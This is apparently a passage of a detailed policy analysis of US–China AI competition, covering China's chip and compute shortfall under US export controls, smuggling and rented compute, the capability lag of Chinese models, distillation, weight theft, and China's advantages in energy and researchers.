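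Direct rule over foreigners is a much bigger step. The nearest precedent is Hong Kong, where China is installing tens of thousands of facial-recognition cameras. Hong Kong's own courts and far greater freedoms than the mainland's did not protect it. But it has been Chinese territory since 1997, and Beijing had troops there and the final say over its laws. People in Taiwan, which the Party also claims, have good reason to see Hong Kong and Xinjiang as a forecast of life under Chinese rule. That forecast would apply to people in Brazil or Germany only if China first gained control of their countries, and the cameras in Xinjiang are not evidence that it would try.

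## How large is China's compute deficit under export controls?

The argument that China could dominate other countries with AI assumes that its companies can reach the frontier, and their biggest shortage is chips. Estimates of the shortage vary widely, but most put US compute at more than ten times China's. Since November 2026, US rules have also threatened the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad, which makes up between a fifth and just over a third of their supply.

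### Where Chinese chipmaking is stuck

Companies such as Nvidia and Huawei design AI chips, and contract factories called foundries make them. A foundry prints circuits onto silicon wafers and cuts the wafers into pieces called dies. One or more dies go into a package with fast memory to form a finished chip. Nvidia uses TSMC in Taiwan, the world's most advanced foundry. American rules stop Chinese designers from using TSMC for advanced AI chips, so they depend on foundries in China, mainly SMIC.

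Foundries print circuits with light, and shorter wavelengths can print finer ones. The most advanced factories use extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes and which China cannot buy. SMIC has to use older deep-ultraviolet machines and expose the same layer several times, which is slower and causes more defects. McGuire writes in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, that this has left SMIC stuck at 7-nanometer technology. Nvidia last used that generation for its A100 chip, released in 2020.

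SMIC doesn't publish its yield, the share of dies on a wafer that work, but there are signs of trouble. On Huawei's roadmap, the Ascend 950 chips planned for 2026 are less powerful than the Ascend 910C that it was already selling. McGuire thinks this could mean that Chinese foundries struggle to make the 910C in large numbers. SMIC also has little room to make more chips. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports that SMIC was running at 98 percent of capacity in November and that buyers such as DeepSeek faced waits of over a year for the latest chips.

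High-bandwidth memory (HBM) may be an even tighter limit. It consists of memory chips stacked beside the processor that supply data fast enough to keep it busy. The US restricted HBM sales to China in December 2024. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei could produce up to 1.5 million processor dies in 2025 but finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips, because it was short of HBM. Epoch AI still considered HBM the main bottleneck this October, according to *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a report in the Russian trade publication ServerNews.

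Some of Huawei's "domestic" chips use dies made in Taiwan. McGuire reports that Huawei illicitly obtained nearly three million dies from TSMC in 2023 and 2024. By one count, Huawei has supplied about 600,000 Ascend 910Bs and 650,000 910Cs. Since each 910C contains two dies, those chips would have needed about 1.9 million dies, so the TSMC dies could have been enough for all of them.

### Four sources of compute

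That count comes from ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an early 2026 attempt to add up every chip Chinese companies could use.

| Source | Estimate in H100-equivalents | 90 percent range | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | SMIC has almost no spare capacity |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | Nvidia has stopped shipping its H200 chip to China |
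| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | Trade data suggest that large shipments continued |
| Compute rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million | Large rentals depend on American licenses |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | 4.6 million in a newer estimate |

A second ChinaTalk analyst estimated the total from the compute that Chinese models seemed to need and also reached about 2.8 million. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, published the newer total in an October study and expected it to reach 8.8 million in 2027. Growth during 2026 probably explains part of the difference between the two totals.

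Counting chips in H100-equivalents can mislead because the unit measures theoretical speed. ChinaTalk's total treats a 910C as about 0.77 of an H100, but DeepSeek's researchers found that it performed 60 percent as well as an H100. The unit also undervalues Nvidia's H20, a chip for the Chinese market with modest processing power but very fast memory, which is good for running models though poor for training them.

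Smuggling is especially hard to measure. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the total through 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI added up chips reportedly missing from legitimate supply chains and separately estimated sales by black-market dealers in China. Two cases account for most of the missing chips. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers, and Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported about 50,000 more Nvidia chips than Nvidia could find at its sites. The main unknown is the share of smuggling that outsiders detect, which Epoch AI puts at only a quarter in its central guess.

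SemiAnalysis believes smuggling is larger still. In *No Red Flags*, published on December 4, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) say that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. If an H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is enough power for roughly 1.1 million of them. Newer chips do more work per watt, so the figure in H100-equivalents would be higher.

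The public evidence for SemiAnalysis's estimate of 1.5 gigawatts is a mismatch in trade statistics. By value, China reports importing 75 times more servers from Taiwan than Taiwan reports sending there. Taiwan records where it first ships a server and China records where it was made, so servers that travel through Malaysia appear only in China's figures. Many of these are ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China. But the ones arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, which suggests they are AI servers. SemiAnalysis sells its fuller data, so outsiders cannot easily check the estimate.

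Until November, renting was the easiest way for Chinese companies to use the best chips, because it was legal. Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Tencent made a $1.2 billion deal for 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Japan. Nobody outside the industry knows the total. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (2026) estimates between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents, and the true figure is probably near the low end.

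### From the first chip ban to the H200

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, first restricted AI chips in October 2022, when it stopped sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's A100. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which calculated about as fast as the restricted chips but exchanged data with each other more slowly. They remained legal for a year, until the Bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) covered them too. Nvidia then designed the H20, and Chinese customers bought nearly 1.5 million before Washington restricted it in April 2025.

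In July 2025 Washington agreed to license the H20 again, but Chinese authorities told companies not to buy it, according to Brookings' *Ball game's over*. In December, Donald Trump approved sales of the H200, which has about six times the H20's processing power. Since January 2026, the bureau has reviewed applications to sell the H200 case by case. The conditions in the Federal Register limit China to half as many of a given chip as American customers receive, and require buyers to screen remote users.

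These sales could have greatly increased China's compute. The Institute for Progress (2026) estimated that the rule could allow sales of up to one million chips, with about four times as much compute as China could manufacture that year. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), another American think tank, put the limit at 890,000. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* estimates that selling that many would raise China's processing power by more than 250 percent over its projected level for 2026.

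Instead, Beijing kept many of them out. Reuters reported on November 5 that Beijing had withheld approval for about 600,000 H200s to enter from Hong Kong. An H200 has about the same processing power as an H100, so by ChinaTalk's count, Beijing was holding back more compute than China had ever legally imported. Nvidia later confirmed that it had stopped shipping H200s to China, even though it had some American licenses.

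McGuire interpreted Beijing's earlier refusal of the H20 as a tactic to get better chips. That became harder to believe once Washington offered a much better chip and Beijing held it back too. Beijing may be bargaining for something even better, but it has also urged companies to use Chinese chips, and a simpler explanation is that it wants to protect the market for them.

### The rule on rented compute

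On May 31, 2026, Washington issued guidance on Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries, but a Chinese company could still rent chips that someone else owned. Since 2009, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had held that supplying computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A rule that took effect on November 19 narrows this exemption. Unusually, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it, according to BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

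The rule regulates the supply of chips rather than the rental contract. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a license if they know that a data center will use them to give Chinese companies "significant" compute. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, the government's measure of how fast a chip calculates. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) equates 790 million units with roughly 50,000 H100s, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. Tencent's 15,000 chips in Japan would be about 50 times the threshold, if a B200 equals 2.5 H100s.

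The rule adds together sites that share resources as one system, so a company cannot get around the threshold by dividing the work among them. It also applies when a data center's owner finds Chinese customers after the chips have arrived. Data centers that already served Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need licenses too, with an exception for qualifying American companies.

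There are several gaps:

- Chinese companies can still build data centers in the United States and use them from China, as Nanos and colleagues point out. The Carnegie Endowment suspects that they have preferred other countries because Washington can gather intelligence more easily at home.
- The rule depends on what the exporter knows, so a Chinese customer hiding behind a shell company may escape it.
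- Unconnected data centers can each provide compute below the threshold. This would suit a company running finished models better than one training a new model, which needs many chips working together.
- Existing data centers that don't get a license risk losing access to future chips. An owner that needs no more American chips might accept that risk.

The rule could still change, because the bureau is taking comments until January 19, but it has already had effects. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that it "sets everyone back in China" and would probably delay his company's next models, according to ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026). Banks paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data center that would serve ByteDance. Nvidia had started to limit Chinese rentals even before the rule. Downing (2026) reported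 in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that Nvidia was imposing a 51 percent non-Chinese quota on its cloud partners, and that the black-market price of a rack of B300 chips had reached $2.8 million.

### What losing the rented chips would cost

Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, estimates that overseas data centers supply roughly 30 percent of Chinese companies' AI compute. The Institute for Progress projected that this overseas compute would equal about one million H100s at the end of 2026. If both are right, Chinese companies' total compute would be about 3.3 million H100-equivalents (1 million ÷ 0.30), and losing everything abroad would leave them with about 2.3 million.

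These inputs come from different sources, which may not count the same things. The result changes considerably when both numbers come from one source.

| Basis | Rented abroad | Total | Share lost | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hutong's share and the Institute for Progress's count | 1.0 million | 3.3 million | 30 percent | 2.3 million |
| Institute for Progress alone | 1.0 million | 4.6 million | 22 percent | 3.6 million |
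| ChinaTalk alone, early 2026 | 1.03 million | 2.8 million | 36 percent | 1.8 million |

Chinese companies probably won't lose all their rented compute, since Washington can grant licenses and some customers will find ways around the rule. But they could lose more in future growth than they lose immediately. The Institute for Progress had expected rented compute to reach 2.8 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. Without any rented compute, China's projected total for that year falls from 8.8 million to 6 million. That is still well above the current total, but it assumes that legal imports and smuggling continue as the institute expected.

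The rented chips are also important out of proportion to their number, because they include some of the best chips Chinese companies can use. ChinaTalk doubted that they were useful for large training runs, since data takes time to travel between China and the data centers. But Alibaba and ByteDance have reportedly trained models in Southeast Asia, which is strong evidence that the delay wasn't a serious obstacle. Start-ups such as Moonshot AI may suffer most, because they would have to rent scarce chips in China from larger competitors.

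### How far ahead is the United States?

The best-known estimate, from McGuire's analysis, is that Huawei will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent as much in 2027. Anthropic cites these figures as a forecast, but they are McGuire's optimistic case for Huawei, which assumes that it will make two million AI chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, twice his central estimates. In his central case, the figures are under 3 percent in 2026 and 1 percent in 2027. McGuire also assumed that Nvidia would increase its production by 50 percent a year. Epoch AI's more recent estimate for 2026, as ServerNews reports it, is similar, at less than 4 percent.

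Other estimates compare different things, so their ratios vary.

| Estimate | What it compares | Conditions | American advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGuire, optimistic case for Huawei | Yearly output of Nvidia and Huawei | Only those two companies | 25 to 1 in 2026, 50 to 1 in 2027 |
| Institute for Progress, on the H200 decision | Compute from chips produced in 2026 | No exports to China and no smuggling | Between 21 and 49 to 1 |
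| Institute for Progress, October 2026 | Compute for training AI | Before the November rule | About 16 to 1 |
| Study that Anthropic cites | Compute available to each country | Washington tightens its controls | About 11 to 1 |
| ChinaTalk | All AI compute in early 2026 | Americans can use everything that Chinese companies don't | About 6 to 1 |

Ratios based on yearly output are the highest because they leave out the foreign chips that Chinese companies import, smuggle or rent. The 11-to-1 estimate assumes tighter controls, yet it is lower than the 16-to-1 estimate from before the controls tightened. Differences in method evidently matter as much as differences in policy, so none of these numbers can be taken as precise, but all of them show a large American lead.

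A national total also doesn't show how much compute one developer can use. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that China needs only enough chips in one place for a single company to match American training runs. It judged that China had enough to match runs using about 100,000 chips. China spreads its chips among many competing developers, so it uses its total less effectively than it could.

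### Do the controls speed up Chinese self-reliance?

Critics argue that export controls could eventually help China. A Chinese company that can buy Nvidia's chips has little reason to accept slower ones from Huawei. If it has to buy from Huawei, its orders pay for Huawei's research, and its engineers find the faults that Huawei needs to fix. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* cites work by James Lewis of CSIS, who found that badly designed export controls have often undermined the technological lead they were meant to preserve.

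Some of this seems to be happening. Udinmwen (2026), in *A massive Chinese AI infrastructure push may lock Nvidia and AMD out*, describes a $295 billion plan for a national network of data centers that would mostly use Chinese chips. In September, Huawei said its Ascend 960DT training chip would arrive in early 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule. McGuire relied on the old schedule when he wrote that Huawei would not match the H200 until the end of 2027. The Institute for Progress's forecast also allows for rapid growth. If 35 percent of China's 8.8 million H100-equivalents in 2027 come from chips with non-American designs, that is about 3.1 million, more than three times ChinaTalk's figure for early 2026.

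But Beijing wanted its own chip industry long before the controls. Anthropic notes that Beijing launched the Made in China 2025 strategy and a national chip investment fund years earlier. Beijing also discouraged purchases of the H20 and held back the H200 when Washington was willing to allow them. If China pursues self-reliance whether or not it can buy American chips, selling it more would do little to stop that.

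More demand also cannot quickly produce more chips while SMIC is near full capacity and memory is scarce. Chinese chipmakers already have more orders than they can fill because they lack machines and HBM, which the United States and its allies also restrict. The objection is therefore stronger against controls on chips alone than against the combination of controls that China faces. Even after years of effort, Chinese developers were also still heavily dependent on foreign hardware. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, found that developers trained more than 90 percent of notable Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 on Western chips.

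The controls may still speed up China's progress over a decade, especially if its engineers learn to make EUV machines and HBM in large quantities. Whether that would outweigh the compute China loses in the meantime depends on how fast AI improves. Brookings cites a January 2026 article in which Tal Feldman and Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's national security adviser, argue for the tightest enforceable controls if superintelligence is achievable and hard to copy. If AI progress levels off instead, a few years of scarce compute would matter less relative to a Chinese chip industry that no longer needed American suppliers.

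## Does the compute deficit rule China out as first to decisive AI?

Chinese developers have far less compute than their American competitors, yet recent estimates put their best models only about three to nine months behind. The deficit makes it very unlikely that China will build decisive AI first in the next two or three years, if American companies keep roughly their current pace. It is much weaker evidence about who will lead in the 2030s, and it may not stop China from coming a close second.

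### How far behind are Chinese models?

Researchers estimate the capability lag by working out how long ago an American model scored as well on tests as a Chinese model does now. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the shortest recent figure, based on a public index of model scores. On December 3 the leading open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights in November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears.

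This method probably understates the lag slightly. American companies release models weeks or months apart, so they may have passed Kimi's level some time before releasing a model that showed it. Researchers can instead count back to the nearest American model below the Chinese one, which overstates the lag, or fit trend lines to both countries' models, as scaling01 prefers.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses trend lines too. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) treated models as students and test tasks as exam questions. A model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

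1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI then estimated each model's ability and each task's difficulty by fitting the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. On its published scale, a model that scores 400 points higher has ten times the odds of solving a given task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek V4 had an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time.

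CAISI put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the frontier, while the tests DeepSeek chose implied a lag of only about two months. CAISI's figure is more convincing because some of its tests were not fully public. Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a shorter lag.

| Estimate | Lag | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | 3 months | Time since a public closed model first matched Kimi K3.1 Pro |
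| CAISI, July 2026 | About 6 months overall, 4 in cyber skills | Release dates of American models similar to GLM-5.2 |
| Epoch AI, 2023 to about the start of 2026 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 | Chinese and American models on one index of many tests |
| CAISI, May 2026 | About 8 months | Trend lines through results on public and non-public tests |
| Ahmed, November 2026 | Up to 9 months | Press estimate of how far Chinese models may fall behind |

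Reports that give the gap as a small percentage can mislead when a test is too easy to separate the best models. Caixin Global (2026), citing Stanford University's AI Index, reported that the top American and Chinese models were 2.7 percent apart. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 percent in October. In CAISI's evaluation, DeepSeek V4 and GPT-5.5 both scored 96 percent on one set of competition mathematics problems, but on a non-public software test DeepSeek V4 scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent.

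About six months is a reasonable central estimate for models that outsiders can test.

### What a lag of months means

METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR found that time horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours.

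If a follower is L months behind on this trend, the leader's time horizon is longer by a factor of 2^(L/3.6).

| Lag | Leader's advantage | Follower's time horizon when the leader's is 27 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | About 1.8 times | 15 hours |
| 9 months | About 5.7 times | Just under 5 hours |
| 24 months | About 100 times | 16 minutes |

The last row is the upper end of the lead that Anthropic hopes American companies can secure by 2028. A follower that far behind would have AI that could help only with small jobs, while the leader's models ran long projects.

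The calculation mainly assumes that both countries improve at the same rate. If Chinese time horizons doubled every 4.5 months instead, a nine-month lag would grow to more than 11 months within a year, and the leader's time horizon would go from 5.7 to about nine times as long as China's. The calculation also assumes that the trend continues and that software tasks are a fair guide to other abilities. Even if these assumptions hold, a model with six times the time horizon does not give its owner six times the military or economic power.

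### Why a shortage of compute could widen the gap

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that developers spend most of their compute budget on experiments, such as checking whether a new method still works in larger models, rather than on the final training of a model. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as two leading Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined. A company with a tenth of the compute has to test fewer ideas or test them in smaller models, where some good ideas show little benefit.

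Anthropic argues that this advantage compounds because more experiments lead to better algorithms, which get more out of every chip. A company with more chips could also use more AI models to develop the next one, which would add to the advantage. China's capability lag could then widen even if the ratio of American to Chinese compute stayed the same.

The best evidence that AI already speeds up research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data. They estimated that scores on Anthropic's main index of model ability had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR guessed that AI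 accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current speed-up. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up, and saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

The size of the effect is uncertain. The estimate falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other developers' models, and much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because publishing it might help other developers move faster. This suggests that part of the speed-up comes from methods a competitor could copy.

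Suppose American developers now progress twice as fast as before, while Chinese developers continue at the old pace. The American lead would grow by six months each year, measured at the Americans' new speed. A six-month lead would become 12 months after one year and 18 months after two.

Public models don't show this yet. By Raschka's count, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind when it came out in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind this July. Chinese developers must have sped up too, perhaps partly by using American models in their own research, as Anthropic says they do. American companies may also have made their largest gains in models they have not released.

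Several people expect the gap to widen, and Zhipu AI's chief executive, Tang Jie, has said it may already be widening. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites a CNBC report that limits on chips and distillation could widen the gap through 2027. A Chinese telecom analyst told the newspaper that the gap "could persist for quite some time". The feedback argument is therefore plausible, but the lag in public models is not yet evidence for it.

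### Better algorithms

A Chinese developer could make up for scarce chips by finding better algorithms. Of three ways to use compute more efficiently, Epoch AI thinks only this one could put such a developer ahead. The other two, copying American ideas and distilling American models, mainly help it catch up.

Scarce compute gives Chinese researchers a reason to use it more efficiently, and they lose less from a failed experiment than a company training much larger models would. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with roughly a tenth of the compute OpenAI used for o1, its first reasoning model, although the figure for o1 is speculative. But R1 came out months after o1 and followed its example. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* finds no strong evidence in DeepSeek's models or Kimi K2 that China uses compute more efficiently.

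American companies also have more resources for finding new algorithms. Google and OpenAI developed many of the most important ones, including the Transformer, the design behind modern language models. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for prices.

Good ideas also spread quickly. Academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. An American company that learned a Chinese method could use it with ten times the compute. A Chinese developer could come first this way only if it made a breakthrough that roughly canceled the deficit and kept the method secret long enough to build decisive AI. Epoch AI doesn't rule out a breakthrough that large but thinks one is unlikely.

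### Distillation and stolen weights

Distillation also helps Chinese developers. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October report from the Washington think tank SCSP, compiles Anthropic's accusations against Alibaba, MiniMax, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek. Anthropic says the four companies used about 49,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct at least 44.8 million exchanges with Claude. It attributes more than 28 million of those exchanges to Alibaba, over about six weeks this spring.

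Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation can cut the compute a developer needs severalfold, but less than tenfold. The savings shrink as the new model gets smaller. DeepSeek's R1 scored 80 percent on a hard mathematics test, while a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from it scored 73 percent and a 1.5-billion-parameter version scored 29 percent. Distilled models can do better on popular tests than in general use, and developers still have to train them by trial and error to reason well in many settings.

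Washington began to act against distillation in 2026, when the White House issued a memo on it and the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a bill. Anthropic wants Congress to make distillation clearly illegal and to help American companies share evidence of it. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, think distillation deserves particular attention because it may contribute a lot to Chinese progress and is relatively easy to reduce.

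Nobody knows how much distillation has contributed to Chinese models' progress. SCSP cautions that they could have caught up through good engineering, distillation or both, and that test scores don't show which. The crackdown on distillation may provide better evidence. If it works and the lag then grows sharply, Chinese developers probably depended heavily on American models. But even unlimited distillation would be a poor way to come first, because an American company has to build the stronger model before anyone can copy it.

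Stealing a model's weights would be faster. Thieves would get the whole model at once, including abilities its developer had not released to the public, but they would still have fewer chips to run it on. If AI were doing much of the research by then, the American developer could run more copies and pull ahead again.

Theft could therefore produce a tie, but China would need something else to take the lead. It might steal the weights just before the model became decisive and use them more quickly than the Americans did, or sabotage the American developer while stealing them. Either plan would require excellent timing and enough chips to run the stolen model at scale.

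### One national project

Beijing could also pool the country's chips in a single project. The project's researchers would not have to repeat one another's experiments, and they could train larger models than any Chinese company can now.

Whether a Chinese national project could match an American company depends on how compute is divided among the American companies. If the United States had ten times as much compute as China and four companies shared it equally, each would have 2.5 times as much as all of China. If the national project could gather only half of China's chips, each American company would have five times as much compute as the project. Even with every chip in China, the project could match one of the four companies only if the national ratio fell to 4 to 1.

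Beijing could not use every chip. Some are in other countries, and different kinds of chips do not work together easily. Taking the rest would leave Chinese companies unable to serve their customers and undermine the government's plan to spread AI through the economy. Washington could also respond by combining American companies' efforts. Concentrating its chips would make China a stronger second, but to come first it would also need a large breakthrough or a serious American mistake.

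### An American slowdown

Some people in AI safety want American companies to slow down so that researchers have more time to make advanced AI safe. tilmanr and Schaeffer argue that China's current lag is the wrong measure of whether this would let China catch up. They distinguish the capabilities China develops with its own chips, talent and data from those it gets from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and the use of American models. If American progress stopped, much of the second kind would eventually stop growing too.

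Suppose China is seven months behind and American companies pause for six. If Chinese developers kept up their full pace, they would be one month behind when the pause ended. If half of their progress depended on new American models, they would gain only three months and still be four months behind.

A pause would put China ahead only if it lasted longer than China's lag, and probably much longer. The delay Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) is far shorter. Anthropic has put off training its next model by at least six weeks, and its smaller-scale research continues. A halt of a year or more in the United States alone could let Chinese companies take the lead with less compute, because nobody would be using America's extra compute to build better models.

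### Is decisive AI always two years away?

China probably has its best chance of coming first if decisive AI takes longer to arrive. Epoch AI thinks the compute gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, but is much less certain about the period after that. Chinese factories might make far more advanced chips by then.

Jeffrey Ding doubts that the contest will be over so soon. He points out in ChinAI that in January 2025, Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027. By May 2026, Anthropic was writing about 2028. Ding has heard similar forecasts since 2017 and describes such AI as "always two years away from being two years away". If such AI takes ten years or more to affect national power, today's compute deficit matters much less.

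Ding is right that people who have moved their deadlines deserve less trust when they set new ones. But a missed date does not show that progress is slow, and the evidence from 2026 strongly suggests that it is fast. Time horizons have grown more than twentyfold since March 2025. METR's finding that research at Anthropic has sped up came out months after Ding wrote. If horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would go from 27 hours to about 2,000 hours, a full working year, by the autumn of 2028.

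That extrapolation supports Anthropic's timetable for very capable AI, but it doesn't show when AI would become decisive. A model that can do a year of software work might still be unable to disable another country's nuclear forces. New weapons, factories and robots would take longer to build, and the delay would give China more time to make chips. The pace of AI progress in 2026 therefore weakens Ding's case against short timelines for AI research more than his case that national power will change slowly.

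### First place and a close second

The deficit all but rules China out as first if four conditions hold:

- Decisive AI arrives within about three years.
- American companies keep a large advantage in compute and don't stop using it for longer than the lag.
- They keep the weights of their best models secure.
- No Chinese developer finds an enormous saving in compute and keeps it secret.

The timetable is the most doubtful of these. If decisive AI takes ten years, the current deficit is weak evidence of who will build it, because the result will depend on chip factories that do not exist yet.

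Even if all four conditions hold, China could reach the same level of AI a few months after the United States. The Party could then use it to target dissidents at home, break into foreign computer systems or pressure Taiwan, despite not being first. It would also be well placed to take the lead if American companies suffered a serious accident or stopped work for political reasons.

A close second could also stop anyone from having decisive AI, which by definition requires being far ahead. A three-month lead would give the United States very little time to turn better models into an advantage that China could not undo. But if AI speeds up AI research enough, that lead could grow to two years before China caught up, which would leave much more time.

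## Could energy, factories, robots and talent make up for scarce chips?

China has far fewer AI chips than the United States, but it has more of almost everything else an AI-driven economy would need. It uses more than twice as much electricity, manufactures more, and installs about nine times as many factory robots. It also educates more of the world's leading AI researchers, although many leave. These advantages probably can't close the gap in building frontier AI over the next few years, but some could matter a great deal once AI is good enough to design products and run machines.

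| | China | United States | What it does for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity demand, 2025 | 10,573 TWh | 4,536 TWh | Powers chips, but replaces very few of them |
| Growth in demand, 2025 | 503 TWh | 131 TWh | Makes room for future data centers |
| Generating capacity added, 2025 | About 540 GW | 53 GW | The same |
| Leading AI researchers, by workplace, 2022 | 28 percent of the world's | 42 percent | Multiplies the value of each chip |
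| Share of world manufacturing | 28 percent | 17 percent | Turns capable AI into goods and weapons |
| Industrial robots installed, 2025 | 354,000 | 38,000 | The same, if AI can control them |

### Electricity

China's electricity demand has nearly doubled in a decade, according to the energy think tank Ember's *Global Electricity Review 2026*. It grew by 503 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025. All the world's data centers used 788 TWh that year, according to Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source*. The American total in the table is also Ember's, as reported by Switchgear Magazine.

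The electricity gap between China and the United States is likely to widen. The International Energy Agency's *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth* forecasts that China will add about 2,600 TWh of yearly demand by 2030, roughly what the European Union uses now. It forecasts that the United States will add a little over 420 TWh, about half of it for data centers.

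China's lead looks even larger when measured by new generating capacity, but that measure exaggerates it. China's energy regulator reported 3,890 gigawatts (GW) of capacity at the end of 2025, up 16.1 percent, according to Xinhua's *Solar leads growth in China's power generation capacity* (2026). That implies additions of about 540 GW in a year. American developers added 53 GW and planned 86 GW for 2026, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026). Wind and solar made up more than 430 GW of the Chinese additions, and they produce much less over a year than their capacity implies. The American figure also leaves out small installations such as rooftop panels. China's lead of about four to one in demand growth is a better guide.

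Chinese AI companies already have far more power available than their chips can use. The Institute for Progress estimated in October that China has the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s. At about 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, these would draw about 6.4 GW. Over a full year, that is 56 TWh, or around half a percent of China's electricity. The true figure will differ because Huawei's chips do less work per watt and some of the chips are abroad, but even three times as much would be under 2 percent.

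Cheap power can partly make up for lower chip quality, because it lets a company run older, less efficient chips that would cost too much to operate elsewhere. But extra electricity doesn't make a chip calculate faster, so the company needs more chips to do the same work, and China's foundries and memory makers are already struggling to produce enough.

A power shortage in the United States could help China more than China's own power surplus does. If American companies had 11 times as much compute as Chinese ones but could power only half of it, they would still lead by 5.5 to 1. For the two countries to be level, ten of every 11 American chips would have to sit idle. Electricity could become a much larger advantage for China in the 2030s if Chinese factories could mass-produce advanced chips, because China could run the chips without waiting years for new power plants.

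### Researchers

The think tank MacroPolo traced the careers of researchers whose papers appeared at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. Among roughly the top fifth, 47 percent had earned their first degree in China and 18 percent in the United States, but 42 percent worked in the United States and 28 percent in China. The share working in China had been 11 percent in 2019, so more of these researchers were staying home or returning. These figures are four years old, and they count people who publish, which many researchers at the leading companies no longer do.

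Beijing has tried to keep its experts at home, for example by warning AI leaders about traveling abroad. Such warnings may protect secrets and make it harder for American companies to recruit, but they also limit what Chinese researchers can learn from colleagues abroad and might discourage emigrants thinking of returning.

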